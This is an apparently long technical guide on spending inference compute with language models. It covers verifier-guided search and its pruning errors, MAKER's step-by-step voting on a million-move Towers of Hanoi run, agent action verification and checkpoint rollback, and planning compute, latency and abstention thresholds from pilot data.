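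The guarantee holds only if the final check is exact and every intermediate estimate is within a fixed factor of the true value. A verifier that scores a viable partial solution at zero violates the second condition, and the walk can then never enter that partial solution. PRMs usually aren't guaranteed to meet this condition, because training with squared error limits the difference between score and value instead of their ratio. On a hard problem where good partial solutions have a value of 0.02, a verifier could score all of them at zero and be off by only 0.02. Under a weaker condition on average errors, and without an exact final check, Rohatgi and colleagues prove only that the method gives most good answers a reasonable chance of appearing.

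The walk is also slow. The number of moves in each walk grows with the square of the answer's length, and the total grows with the cube because walks often end at an unfinished answer. A known modification reduces the total to the square. Ignoring constant factors, that is still about 10,000 moves for a 100-step answer and a million for a 1,000-step answer.

VGB worked in small tests, but it mostly used more computation than simpler methods. On the three-letter task with a trained value model, its outputs were closer to the correct distribution than those of step-by-step sampling, and the advantage grew with length. On strings of matched brackets, no setting of the competing methods beat it on both accuracy and variety. When a 500-million-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB reduced the error in the distribution of their lengths from 92 to 70 but hardly changed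 the distribution of data types or the share of distinct test cases. In these tests the walk stopped at the first finished answer, which saves time but loses the exact guarantee. None of the tasks was a mathematical reasoning problem, so VGB's practical value for reasoning models is unproven.

When a search can backtrack, wrongly rejecting a good branch is more harmful than wrongly approving a dead end. The search can return from a dead end after wasting some time, but it may never find the answer if the verifier rejects the only good branch. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports this asymmetry for logic puzzles. Wrongly continuing mainly lengthens the search, while wrongly abandoning good branches makes it fail abruptly beyond a certain error rate. A developer of such a search should therefore set a lenient threshold for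 keeping branches.

Phua and colleagues' main experiments reveal another source of error. They trained transformers with about 6 million parameters on complete records of earlier searches to decide when to backtrack. The decision should depend only on the current state of the puzzle, but the models made different decisions in identical states that the search had reached by different routes. Hiding the earlier decisions from the model removed the inconsistency. The researchers suggest that clearing abandoned branches from the context might help language models too, although they tested only small models on structured tasks.

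### Would stronger models change the result?

One objection to these studies is that they used small generators and weak verifiers. It applies most strongly to Yu and colleagues, who say that the Math-Shepherd data they used to train the PRM was noisy and lacked some step labels. They did not test whether larger verifiers or more training data would reduce the losses. In rStar-Math, better verifiers greatly improved search with the same generator, which also supports the objection.

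The reply is weaker against Cinquin and colleagues, whose PRM was a strong verifier for its size. It had the highest PRMBench score of the seven PRMs that Song and colleagues compared at choosing answers. But Cinquin and colleagues tested only one generator and one PRM, and neither study used a reasoning model that writes long traces and corrects itself. The results therefore don't establish the exact number of attempts at which independent sampling overtakes search for 2026 models.

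Better verifiers are also used on longer traces, where a good branch has to survive more selections. If a good branch survives each selection with probability 0.99 instead of 0.95, its chance of surviving twelve selections rises from 54% to 89%. But even at 0.99, that chance falls to 61% over 50 selections and 13% over 200. A stronger generator reduces this risk because it produces fewer dead ends, but it also needs guidance less often.

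Newer methods have moved away from strict pruning. Joo and Klabjan's rule keeps dissimilar candidates despite their lower scores. PRISM revises complete solutions instead of discarding unfinished ones. Its gains over voting therefore do not show that beam search with a reasoning model as verifier would beat independent attempts.

### How to diagnose a failing search

Several signs suggest that a search is following the verifier's mistakes:

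- Scores keep rising with the budget while accuracy on problems with known answers stays flat or falls.
- Extra candidates per step do not help.
- The surviving partial solutions are near-copies or all descend from the same early step.
- Finished solutions become unusually short or repetitive.
- Results are no worse when the system chooses among candidates at random.

None of these signs proves that selection is at fault. Surviving solutions can resemble each other because only one approach works, and extra candidates are useless if the generator cannot solve the problem. A developer can separate the explanations with a test on problems whose answers are known:

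1. Run guided search and independent sampling at several budgets, counting every token, including discarded candidates and the verifier's own output.
2. Compare both coverage and the accuracy of submitted answers. If coverage is high but accuracy is low, the final choice needs work.
3. For problems that the search fails to solve, complete a sample of the candidates it discarded and of those it kept.
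4. If discarded candidates reach the right answer and the kept ones do not, the verifier is removing good branches. If neither group does, the generator is the more likely cause.

Completing each of 64 candidates 16 times takes 1,024 completions for a single selection, so it makes sense to start with the first selection, where an error affects everything that follows. If the verifier is removing good branches there, the developer can keep more candidates, draw them at random with a preference for high scores, or let each attempt run further before the first selection. If the verifier is reliable only on finished solutions, the developer can use best-of-N, which scores only those.

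## Checking and voting in tasks of thousands of steps

Best-of-N needs at least one correct complete attempt, and in a very long task there may never be one. Suppose an *agent*, a model that acts through software tools, has to copy 5,000 invoices into a new accounting system and gets one in a thousand wrong. About 0.7% of complete runs would have no errors, so the agent would need about 149 runs on average, or 744,000 copied invoices, to get one right. If it instead compared each batch of 100 with the originals and redid any batch that contained an error, it would copy about 5,500 invoices in total. With batches of 1,000, the total would be about 13,600.

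This calculation assumes that the comparison finds every error and that the agent can delete a faulty batch. If the agent has already emailed the invoices to customers, deleting the records does not recall the emails. A system for long tasks therefore has to catch errors close to where they occur, and before the agent acts if the action can't be undone.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes MAKER, a system that checked every step as it solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a tower of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 had failed beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves, according to *Shattering the Illusion*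 (2025), a summary by Cognizant, the company whose AI lab built MAKER.

MAKER handles each move separately:

1. Give the model the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next move, but no other history.
2. Ask for the next move and the position that results from it.
3. Discard the reply if it is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and sample another.
4. Count every remaining reply as a vote, and keep sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
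5. Use the position in the winning answer as the starting point for the next move.

Suppose only two answers compete, the right one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p, and the votes are independent. Take any sequence of votes that the right answer wins. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping every vote gives a mirror image that the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as probable as its mirror image, whatever w is. The right answer is therefore (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one, and since one of them eventually wins,

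P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance that every move is right. The table shows the result for p = 0.99.

| Required lead k | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each additional vote in the required lead makes a wrong move about 99 times less likely, so the lead a task needs grows only with the logarithm of its length. Each move also takes few votes, averaging 4.1 when the required lead is k = 4.

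### Models and cost

To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on a random sample of moves and calculated how much it would cost to have a 95% chance of a perfect run. The table gives some of their results.

| Model | Error per move | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
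| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.7% | 6 | $14,600 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 36% | 29 | $41,900 |

The researchers ran the full task with GPT-4.1-mini and k = 3, and all 1,048,575 moves were right. The $3,500 is a projection from the measured error rate, token prices and reply lengths, not the actual cost of that run. GPT-4.1-nano has a lower price per token, but its error rate means each move would need about 100 votes. The reasoning model o3-mini made slightly fewer errors than GPT-4.1-mini but would have cost nearly three times as much. The open model gpt-oss-20B looked cheapest, but the researchers found its hosting service less reliable than OpenAI's.

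Asking the model for many moves at once would make voting impractical, because long replies rarely agree on every move. By the paper's formula, with GPT-4.1-mini, asking for 1,000 moves at a time would cost about six times as much as asking for one at a time, and asking for 10,000 would cost billions of times as much.

### When the same wrong answer keeps winning votes

The formula assumes that a wrong vote on a move does not make the next vote on it more likely to be wrong. To test this, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves, and it got no move wrong both times. But at an error rate of 0.22%, each run contains only about 22 errors. Even if one error in ten recurred, a test of this size would still find no repeated errors about 10% of the time.

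The full run showed that some errors recur. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. They were both wrong much more often when the researchers accepted long replies and repaired malformed ones. Discarding such replies removed some of the repeated errors. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones, but they were too rare to affect the average error rate much.

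Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some replies treated the first disk in a list as the top one, so they moved disk 13 onto a peg whose top disk was disk 2. Two of the wrong replies printed in the paper gave this move but wrote the resulting position differently, so MAKER counted them as different answers. A vote on the move alone would have combined them. A few lines of code could have rejected the move as illegal, but the experiment was meant to test models without tools.

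Extra votes help when the model is right more often than not on a move, but they hurt when it usually gives the same wrong answer. If the model is right only 60% of the time on ten of the million moves, the chance of getting all ten right is 7% with k = 3 and 84% with k = 10. But if it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one move, the right answer wins 23% of the time with k = 3 and less than 2% with k = 10. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that the same happens in majority voting.

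MAKER has no later check that would catch such a mistake. Its format check confirms that all 20 disks are present, but not that the move was legal, and the next call to the model starts from the wrong position without seeing any earlier position. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that copies of one model are especially prone to such mistakes because they share their training and are influenced by the same prompt. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models.

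### How far the result carries over

The researchers supplied the plan in the prompt, which told the model to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. A short program could follow this rule without error, so the experiment shows how to make an unreliable model follow a known procedure reliably, not that it can solve a new kind of problem. If a plan is wrong, voting on each step only makes the system more likely to carry it out exactly. Cognizant describes planning as the next step.

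Each move also had one right answer, which made votes easy to count. *DIANOIA* (2026) notes that correct programs can differ in form, so their votes may split. If 60% of replies are correct but divide evenly among six versions, each version gets 10%, and a wrong program with 15% of the votes wins. For code, the system can run the programs and compare what they do. For a paragraph of legal analysis, it would need a model to decide which replies agree, and that model can make mistakes.

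A preliminary experiment in the MAKER paper removes part of the first restriction. Agents proposed ways to split a multiplication into smaller problems. Because two plans rarely match word for word, other agents voted on which split to use. With enough votes, GPT-4.1-mini solved all the tested products of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six digits. The system found its own way to divide the work, but multiplication has exact answers and well-known ways to break it down.

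### Choosing an agent's next action

In MAKER, no disk moves until the vote is over. An agent can also compare several proposed actions before it carries one out, which is useful when it cannot return to an earlier state. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, studied this problem with SWE-agent, which repairs software inside a container, an isolated environment for running programs. Saving and restoring a container can break the processes running in it. Repeating all earlier commands in a new container is slow and may lead to a different state. Monte Carlo tree search needs to revisit earlier states, so the researchers used two methods that don't:

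- Before each action, the agent proposes four candidates. A step verifier estimates how likely each is to lead to a successful repair, and the agent carries out only the best one.
- The agent makes several complete runs, each in a new container, and the verifier chooses one of the finished repairs.

The verifier was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 80,000 successful and failed runs. Its labels were based on whether the run eventually solved the problem, so it estimates a step's value, meaning how likely the run is to succeed from there, rather than whether the step is correct. Training worked best when the targets combined the final result with the verifier's own estimates from later in the run, which are less noisy than the result alone.

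The table gives success rates on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | Qwen agent, 72B | GPT-4o agent |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Verifier chooses each action | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Verifier chooses among 5 runs | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Both, with 5 runs | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Both, with 10 runs | 44.1% | not tested |

For the Qwen agent, checking each action helped as much as making five complete runs. The agent also generates less text this way, because it writes four short proposals per step instead of four more runs, although the verifier has to assess each proposal. The verifier helped GPT-4o even though it was not trained on any GPT-4o runs. These results come from only 50 problems, so each problem counts for two percentage points. On the full benchmark, the Qwen agent reached 40.8% with eight candidates per action and 15 runs.

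All these figures include a simpler check. If the agent ran out of context or otherwise finished without submitting a repair, the system restarted the run, up to ten times. This alone raised the Qwen agent's success rate from 16.2% to 22.8%.

The method had limits also seen in searches over mathematical solutions. Using more than eight candidates per action did not improve results further, and choosing actions by score raised the scores of failing runs as well as successful ones. Zainullina and colleagues suggest retraining the verifier on the failures its guidance produces.

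Newer benchmarks directly test the verifiers that check agents' steps. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) turns recorded runs into single decisions, each with the user's request, the actions and results so far, and a correct and an incorrect next action to choose between. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests 20 models against human labels of tool-using agents' steps. The models could be biased towards approving steps and struggled to recognise neutral ones. Locating errors is also unreliable, as GPRM's results on failed agent runs showed. An unreliable verifier may be acceptable if the agent can undo its work, but an agent about to make a payment needs a verifier with a much lower false-accept rate.

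### Returning to a checkpoint

After an action, the system can inspect the result instead of relying on the agent's account of it. In the invoice example, it would read each record back from the new system and compare the totals after every batch. If they match, it saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the state that it can return to. It should keep several old checkpoints, because an error that the comparison misses will be in every later checkpoint.

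The agent's context and its environment have to be rolled back together. Otherwise, the agent may continue as if a file it edited still contained the edit. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both and keeps a record of the abandoned attempts, so the agent can use what it learned from them. The paper also describes DeltaBox, a 2026 system that restores the files and running processes of an agent's isolated environment. Such tools may remove part of the obstacle Zainullina and colleagues faced.

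Restoring a checkpoint cannot undo effects outside the system. Suppose an agent pays a supplier and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. If the system returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, the agent may pay again. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found that none guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. Google's documentation for its agent framework warns that rewinding does not reverse external effects.

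*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives three conditions, any of which makes a retry safe: evidence that the action never happened, an action that has no further effect when repeated, or a way to detect duplicates. A payment system can meet the last condition by attaching a unique number to each payment and rejecting any second request with the same number. The agent has to reuse the number after a restart, so the number must be stored outside the state that is rolled back.

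Few systems for long-running agents offer any way to undo changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents' memory and stored state, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Some of those mechanisms only correct an agent's stored facts, and ways to undo external effects were even rarer.

### Which actions allow search

Some systems delay external effects until they have checked the work as a whole. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) groups an agent's actions into a transaction, holds back the irreversible ones, and releases them only after checking the combined result. The invoice agent could queue all its emails and send them once the totals match. Delaying an effect works only if the agent can continue without it. An agent negotiating with a supplier, for example, has to send its first email before it can read the reply.

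*WebOperator* (2025), a tree search for agents that use websites, allows irreversible actions but adjusts the search after them. Before a click, it treats a button as potentially destructive unless it has a label such as "back" or "search". It also checks for types of web request that usually change data on the server. Once it confirms that an action was destructive, it discards all earlier states and makes the current page the root of the tree. This prevents the search from returning to a page that no longer reflects the state of the site, but it does not undo the damage if the action was wrong.

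| Action | Can the system try alternatives? | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating, drafting or reading a file | Yes | On the result |
| Editing files in an isolated copy | Yes, if it can restore the copy or start a new one | Tests on the resulting state |
| Making a booking that it can cancel | A few, if cancelling is cheap | Before booking, then on the confirmation |
| Sending an email or paying a supplier | Only as proposals, before acting | Before the action |

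The same command can belong in different rows depending on where it runs. Deleting a customer record is easy to reverse in a test copy of the database, but not in a live database without a backup. A developer can therefore let the agent try alternatives in more of a task by giving it a copy to work on and checking the changes before applying them to the original.

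## Setting the compute and latency budget

Extra attempts and checks use more computation, and some of them also make the user wait longer. Suppose a system makes N attempts of L tokens each and checks every attempt k times, writing V tokens per check. In total it generates

N(L + kV)

tokens. With 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens and one 5,000-token check of each, the total is 16 × 15,000 = 240,000 tokens, 24 times as many as for a single attempt. If all the attempts run in parallel, however, the user waits only for 15,000 tokens, or 1.5 times as long. At 100 tokens per second, the wait rises from 100 seconds to 150.

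Checking a single attempt step by step uses fewer tokens than the parallel system but takes longer. Suppose the attempt has 50 steps of 200 tokens, and a verifier writes a 1,000-token critique of each step before the generator continues. The total is 50 × 1,200 = 60,000 tokens, a quarter of what the parallel system uses. Each step has to wait for the critique of the previous one, so the user waits ten minutes, six times as long as for an unchecked attempt. If the system finished the attempt and then checked all 50 steps at once, the wait would be only 1.1 times as long as for an unchecked attempt, but the system would then have to redo everything after the first error.

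The formula leaves out the tokens that the verifier reads. If the verifier reads the solution up to that point before writing each of the 50 critiques, it reads 255,000 tokens in total, unless the system stores and reuses its earlier processing.

### Trained scorers, memory and slow branches

A trained PRM scores a finished solution in a single pass and generates no tokens, so V is zero. A PRM as large as the generator does about as much arithmetic to read a solution as the generator did to write it, but it processes all the tokens at once, so it adds very little latency.

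In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025), judging 32 solutions with the generative verifier Heimdall took 3,424 seconds, more than twice as long as writing them and over 2,000 times as long as judging them with a trained scorer. On AIME 2025, methods built on the trained scorer did better at every time budget below 22.5 minutes. A developer with a short time limit may therefore have to accept a scorer that is worse at locating errors.

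Attempts can run in parallel only if they fit in memory. While a model writes, the hardware stores intermediate results for every token so far in the KV cache. If only four of the 16 attempts fit at once, the system has to run four batches, and the wait grows from 1.5 times that of a single attempt to six times. Branches of a search share their opening steps, so the system can store the results for those steps once. *Democratizing Agentic AI with Fast Test-Time Scaling on the Edge* (2025) describes a scheduler that runs branches with a common beginning together, so it evicts less from memory between batches.

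Verifiers are more efficient when they check many candidates at once, but the first candidates then have to wait for the rest. SpecScale, the system in *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), queues verification requests and processes them in large batches. When few users are active, the queue can take a long time to fill, so SpecScale postpones a request at most six times.

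When attempts run in parallel, the slowest one often determines the wait. Suppose 90% of attempts take 10,000 tokens and 10% take 30,000. The average attempt takes 12,000 tokens, but at least one of 16 is long 81% of the time, so the average wait for all 16 is about 26,300. A system that votes as soon as 12 attempts have finished would wait for only 10,000 tokens 98% of the time. But the long attempts it leaves out may be the ones that solve a hard problem. Beam search has to wait for its slowest branch at every step.

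### More attempts or more checks

A developer can spend the same compute on 16 attempts with one check each or on 24 unchecked attempts and a majority vote. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared these options at equal compute. Its generative verifiers scored each solution up to 32 times, and the system submitted the one with the highest average score.

In a test of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on MATH, verification was clearly better than majority voting when both used the same number of solutions, but it needed eight times as much compute to reach the same accuracy, counting all tokens. Verification matched voting with a quarter as many solutions when a fine-tuned copy of the model checked each one 32 times. Each check could be twice as long as a solution, so generating and checking a solution could take 1 + 32 × 2 = 65 times as much compute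 as generating it alone.

| Generator and problems | Verifier | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MATH | Fine-tuned | 8 times | 3.8% for 128 times the compute |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | Fine-tuned | 64 times | 5.4% for 512 times |
| Llama 8B, AIME 2024 | Fine-tuned | 16 times | Nearly double for 256 times |
| Llama 70B, MATH | Prompted | 4 times | 1.7% for 64 times |
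| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4 times | 2.5% for 16 times |

Voting was still more accurate than verification at small budgets in every case, including with the reasoning model QwQ. On MATH, voting stopped improving after about 128 solutions, and only verification benefited from more compute. Verification helped most on hard problems, where the right answer is often too rare to win a vote. A prompted verifier needed up to 16 times as much compute as a fine-tuned one to reach the same accuracy. The comparison covers only questions with short answers that a program can match.

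For the Llama model on MATH, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution in proportion to C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. With 16 times the budget, a developer following this rule would generate about 4.9 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.9 times as often.

### Planning from a pilot

Iyengar compared such rules with a planner called SPLIT, which fits the success formula for imperfect verifiers to a small labelled pilot and picks the combination of models, attempts, checks and thresholds with the highest predicted success. The table shows how many percentage points each method fell short of the best choice in hindsight, on problems outside the pilot. It measures the compute for each attempt by the size of the model.

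| Method | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the strongest model | 0.9 (CodeContests) | 12.4 (MATH) |
| Adapted rule from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 (MATH-500) | 12.0 (MATH) |
| One judge call per attempt | 0.1 (MATH-500) | 2.6 (GPQA) |
| Nine judge calls per attempt | 1.7 (MATH-500) | 3.8 (GPQA) |
| Planner | 0.02 (GPQA) | 0.8 (CodeContests) |

No fixed rule did well everywhere, but the two largest losses are somewhat artificial. One attempt by the 70-billion-parameter Llama model used about as much compute as eight by the 8-billion-parameter model. The smallest budgets didn't allow even one attempt under the first two rules, so they produced no answers, while the planner made three attempts with the small model and solved 36% of the problems. Few developers would follow a rule that returns no answer. Iyengar also adapted the second rule, applying the exponents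 to choices that Singhi and colleagues did not study. The losses on GPQA, where extra judge calls helped, are better evidence against fixed rules.

In software repair, the right verifier setting depends on the number of attempts. On SWE-Bench Verified, filtering a single attempt at a threshold of 0.5 lowered success from 32.5% to 25.1%. The planner used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Keeping the threshold at 0.5 throughout lost an average of 2.6 points.

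The planner's result depends on how it models the verifier. A version that assumed the verifier had the same error rates on every software problem lost 2.4 points, almost as much as the fixed threshold, while a version that let the rates vary lost 0.3. Choosing automatically between the two lost 0.6 points. The planner's forecasts could be several points off without much harm, because most of the error affected all the options equally and didn't change their ranking.

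A developer can run a pilot without this software:

1. Collect a few hundred questions like those the system will face, with known answers, and set half of them aside.
2. Sample 8 to 64 attempts at each remaining question from every model under consideration. Record whether each attempt is right, how many tokens it uses and how long it takes.
3. Run every verifier on these attempts and save its scores.
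4. Draw smaller groups from the saved attempts to simulate each combination of model, attempts, checks and threshold that meets the cost and time limits.
5. Choose the best combination and measure it once on the questions set aside.

The pilot needs only one set of 32 attempts per question, because the developer can simulate any smaller number from that set. It must use the models that the developer will deploy. In one of Iyengar's tests, small pilots that used only the oldest of 175 software agents badly underestimated what the later ones could do. The developer also has to measure waiting time under realistic load, because Iyengar's model adds up the time of all attempts as if none ran in parallel.

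### How many labels a claimed gain needs

Picking the best-scoring of many budgets favours one that did well by chance. To guard against this, the error margins have to hold at every budget at once. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, worked out what this requires for best-of-N, using 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They aimed to estimate accuracy at every budget from 1 to 64 attempts to within 3.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

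A standard design with a fixed sample size needs 192,000 generated answers for this. The adaptive design needed 79,133 answers and 6,160 correctness labels. In each round, it starts two fresh series of attempts at every question and uses the disagreements between them to measure how much chance affects the result. It stops collecting data for a budget once the margin of error for that budget is narrow enough. Many answers were identical, so the grader had to judge only 256 different ones. Proofs or reports rarely repeat word for word, so experts grading them could have to judge closer to 6,160.

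Even this effort may not confirm a small gain. Two estimates that each have a margin of 3.1 points will have overlapping ranges unless they differ by more than 6.2 points. Best-of-64 raised accuracy on these questions by only about three points, from 73.6% to 76.7%. Halving the margin would roughly quadruple the largest part of the budget.

The guarantee also covers only those 100 questions. To extend it to new questions of the same kind, Sarkar and Baichoo widen every margin by √(ln(2K/α)/(2m)), where K is the number of budgets, m the number of questions and α the extra risk of error. With 64 budgets and α = 0.05, this adds 20 points to each margin for 100 questions and 3.1 points for about 4,000.

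Comparing two settings chosen in advance takes far fewer questions. Suppose only the new setting is right on 9% of questions, and only the old one is right on 6%. The gain is 3 percentage points, and its standard error is about √(0.149/n) for n questions. About 640 questions are enough for the 95% confidence interval to exclude zero. A developer can therefore use a small pilot to choose a setting and a larger test to support a public claim about it.

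Best-of-N often doesn't need a large budget. Sarkar and Baichoo examined 185 combinations of stored answers and verifiers, and in half of them accuracy was within 3.1 points of its best value by ten attempts. The generators were older Llama models, so accuracy may level off at a different number of attempts with newer ones.

### Stopping early and escalating hard questions

A system can save compute by stopping as soon as the verifier accepts an attempt, but making attempts one at a time takes longer. Suppose each attempt at a question is right half the time, the verifier makes no mistakes, and the system allows eight attempts.

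| Attempts started together | Average attempts made | Average wait, in attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 |

All three have the same 99.6% chance of success. Compared with the last row, starting four at a time nearly halves the compute but increases the wait by 6%.

With an imperfect verifier, later accepted attempts are no more likely to be right than the first, so a system that picks at random among accepted attempts can stop at the first one without losing accuracy. In simulations with programming problems, Iyengar found that stopping there saved 5% to 25% of the compute budget with about the same success rate. Using the saved compute on unsolved problems raised the success rate by 0.56 points on average. The savings are smallest on hard problems, because the system seldom accepts an early attempt.

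A system can also stop partway through an attempt. Kim and colleagues adapted their joint verifier, which compares parallel attempts, to work on unfinished ones. Whenever an attempt reaches a word such as "Wait", the system prompts the generator for a provisional answer and estimates the chance that it is right. It stops all the attempts once one estimate passes a threshold. This method reached the same peak accuracy as the other verifiers in less than half the time. It saves time because the verifier takes only milliseconds, whereas a generative verifier would take longer than the time saved by stopping early.

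A poor stopping rule can do worse than a smaller, fixed number of attempts. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) tested a rule that stops when one answer is far enough ahead. On hard problems, the rule scored 46.9% with an average of about five attempts, compared with 50.7% for always making four. Even with thresholds chosen with knowledge of the results, the rule needed an average of 10.6 attempts to stay within one point of a fixed 16 in every subject. An early lead can come from a common wrong answer, and stopping then prevents later attempts from correcting it.

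Escalation starts with a method that uses little compute and moves to a more intensive one only when the first result is doubtful. If the first attempt is accepted for 80% of questions and the rest go to the 16-attempt system above, the average compute is 1 + 0.2 × 24 = 5.8 times that of a single attempt, instead of 24 times. But wrong answers that pass the first check never reach the second stage, so the first check's false-accept rate limits the accuracy of the whole system.

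The same idea applies to verifiers. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (2026) used three levels of checking on 100 school math problems. The lightest check confirmed that the solution contained a readable answer, the next solved the problem again and compared answers, and the last did so five times and took the majority. A method that weighed the compute each check used against the evidence it provided settled easy and medium questions first, before using much compute on hard ones. The same model, Qwen3-8B, wrote and checked the solutions, so agreement could also mean that it had repeated a mistake. Snell and colleagues' results by difficulty also support allocating compute unevenly.

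### Declining to answer

When a wrong answer does more harm than none, the system can refuse to answer if the verifier's score is too low. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, asks how many labelled traces it takes to guarantee a limit on the error rate among accepted answers. Suppose a developer chooses among 20 possible thresholds and wants 90% confidence that at most 10% of accepted answers are wrong. Dividing the remaining 10% risk equally among the thresholds allows 0.5% for each. If 10% of accepted answers were wrong, a sample of 51 would contain no errors with probability 0.9^51, or about 0.46%, so the developer needs at least 51 accepted traces, all error-free. If 5% of the accepted traces are wrong, the developer needs about 195. A developer who fixes one threshold in advance needs only 22 error-free accepted traces.

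These numbers count only accepted traces, so a system that accepts half of all traces needs about twice as many labels. In Balaji's experiments on school math problems, with 67 to 158 labelled problems per model, the standard method usually could not certify any threshold when the target was three-quarters of the model's ordinary error rate. An improved method raised the average share of questions answered at that target from 5% to 16%.

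The 90% guarantee can mislead when calibration rarely produces a threshold, because calibrations that end without one count as successes. If only one calibration in eight produces a threshold, up to 80% of those thresholds could break the promised limit without violating the guarantee. In one simulation, calibration produced a threshold 0.4% of the time, and 69% of those thresholds were wrong. The excess error was usually small, at 4% to 12% of the target.

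Changing the questions weakened the guarantee more. When Balaji applied certified thresholds to other benchmarks, the error rate exceeded the target in 40 of 45 cases where the new questions were harder and in none of the 27 where they were easier. Selecting among attempts also weakened the guarantee. When the system submitted the highest-scoring of 32 attempts, the error rate among accepted answers was 1.12 to 1.52 times the target in three of four cases. Developers should therefore calibrate on the answers that remain after selection and recalibrate when the questions or the generator change.

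### A longer trace or a stronger model

The compute for 16 checked attempts could be used in other ways. The table compares options that use the same total compute, assuming that parallel attempts all fit in memory and take equally long.

| Use of 24 times the compute | Wait | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 24 attempts and a majority vote | 1 time | Right answers being the most common |
| 16 attempts with one check each | 1.5 times | A verifier that rejects wrong answers |
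| One trace of 240,000 tokens | At least 24 times | A generator that benefits from more text |
| One attempt by a model that costs 24 times as much per token | Depends on the model's speed | A sufficiently better model |

A longer trace is the slowest option, and its benefit depends on how the model uses the extra text. In the traces that Kang, Deng and colleagues studied, text after the first candidate answer added at most 3.5 points. More reasoning before the first answer may help more. Singhi and colleagues did not compare longer traces with either voting or checking, so their results do not show whether longer traces work better.

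A stronger model can raise the precision ceiling, which extra attempts cannot do. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the ceiling is 32% for a generator that is right 5% of the time and 79% for one that is right 30% of the time. Even if the stronger generator's wrong answers were three times as likely to be accepted, its ceiling would be 56%. Paying for the stronger model may be wasteful if the weaker one already solves most problems within a few attempts and a program can check its answers.

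Whether to always use the strongest model can depend on price. On CodeContests programming problems, Iyengar found that doing so was the best choice when all models cost the same per token, or when the price rose with the square root of model size. When prices rose faster than that, always using the strongest model lost 0.9 points. A pilot should therefore include one attempt by the strongest affordable model as an option, at the price and speed the developer would get.

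### Choosing a starting point

The table gives a first setting to try in a pilot.

| Situation | Start with | Measure in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| A reliable program can check the result | Small parallel batches until one attempt passes | Coverage, and wrong results that pass |
| Short answers, small budget | Majority vote over 8 to 16 attempts | Whether the right answer is usually the most common |
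| Short answers, hard questions, large budget | Many attempts and a fine-tuned generative verifier | Gain over voting at equal total compute |
| Proofs or reports that a program cannot match | Several attempts and a verifier that ranks them | Expert grades of the selected answers |
| A response within seconds | A few parallel attempts and a trained scorer | The slowest responses under real load |
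| Only one attempt is affordable | The best affordable model without a filter | How often a filter rejects right answers |
| A wrong answer is worse than none | A threshold for declining, set on selected answers | Errors among accepted answers, and the share answered |
| Almost no attempt in the pilot is right | A stronger model, or smaller steps with checks | Coverage after the change |
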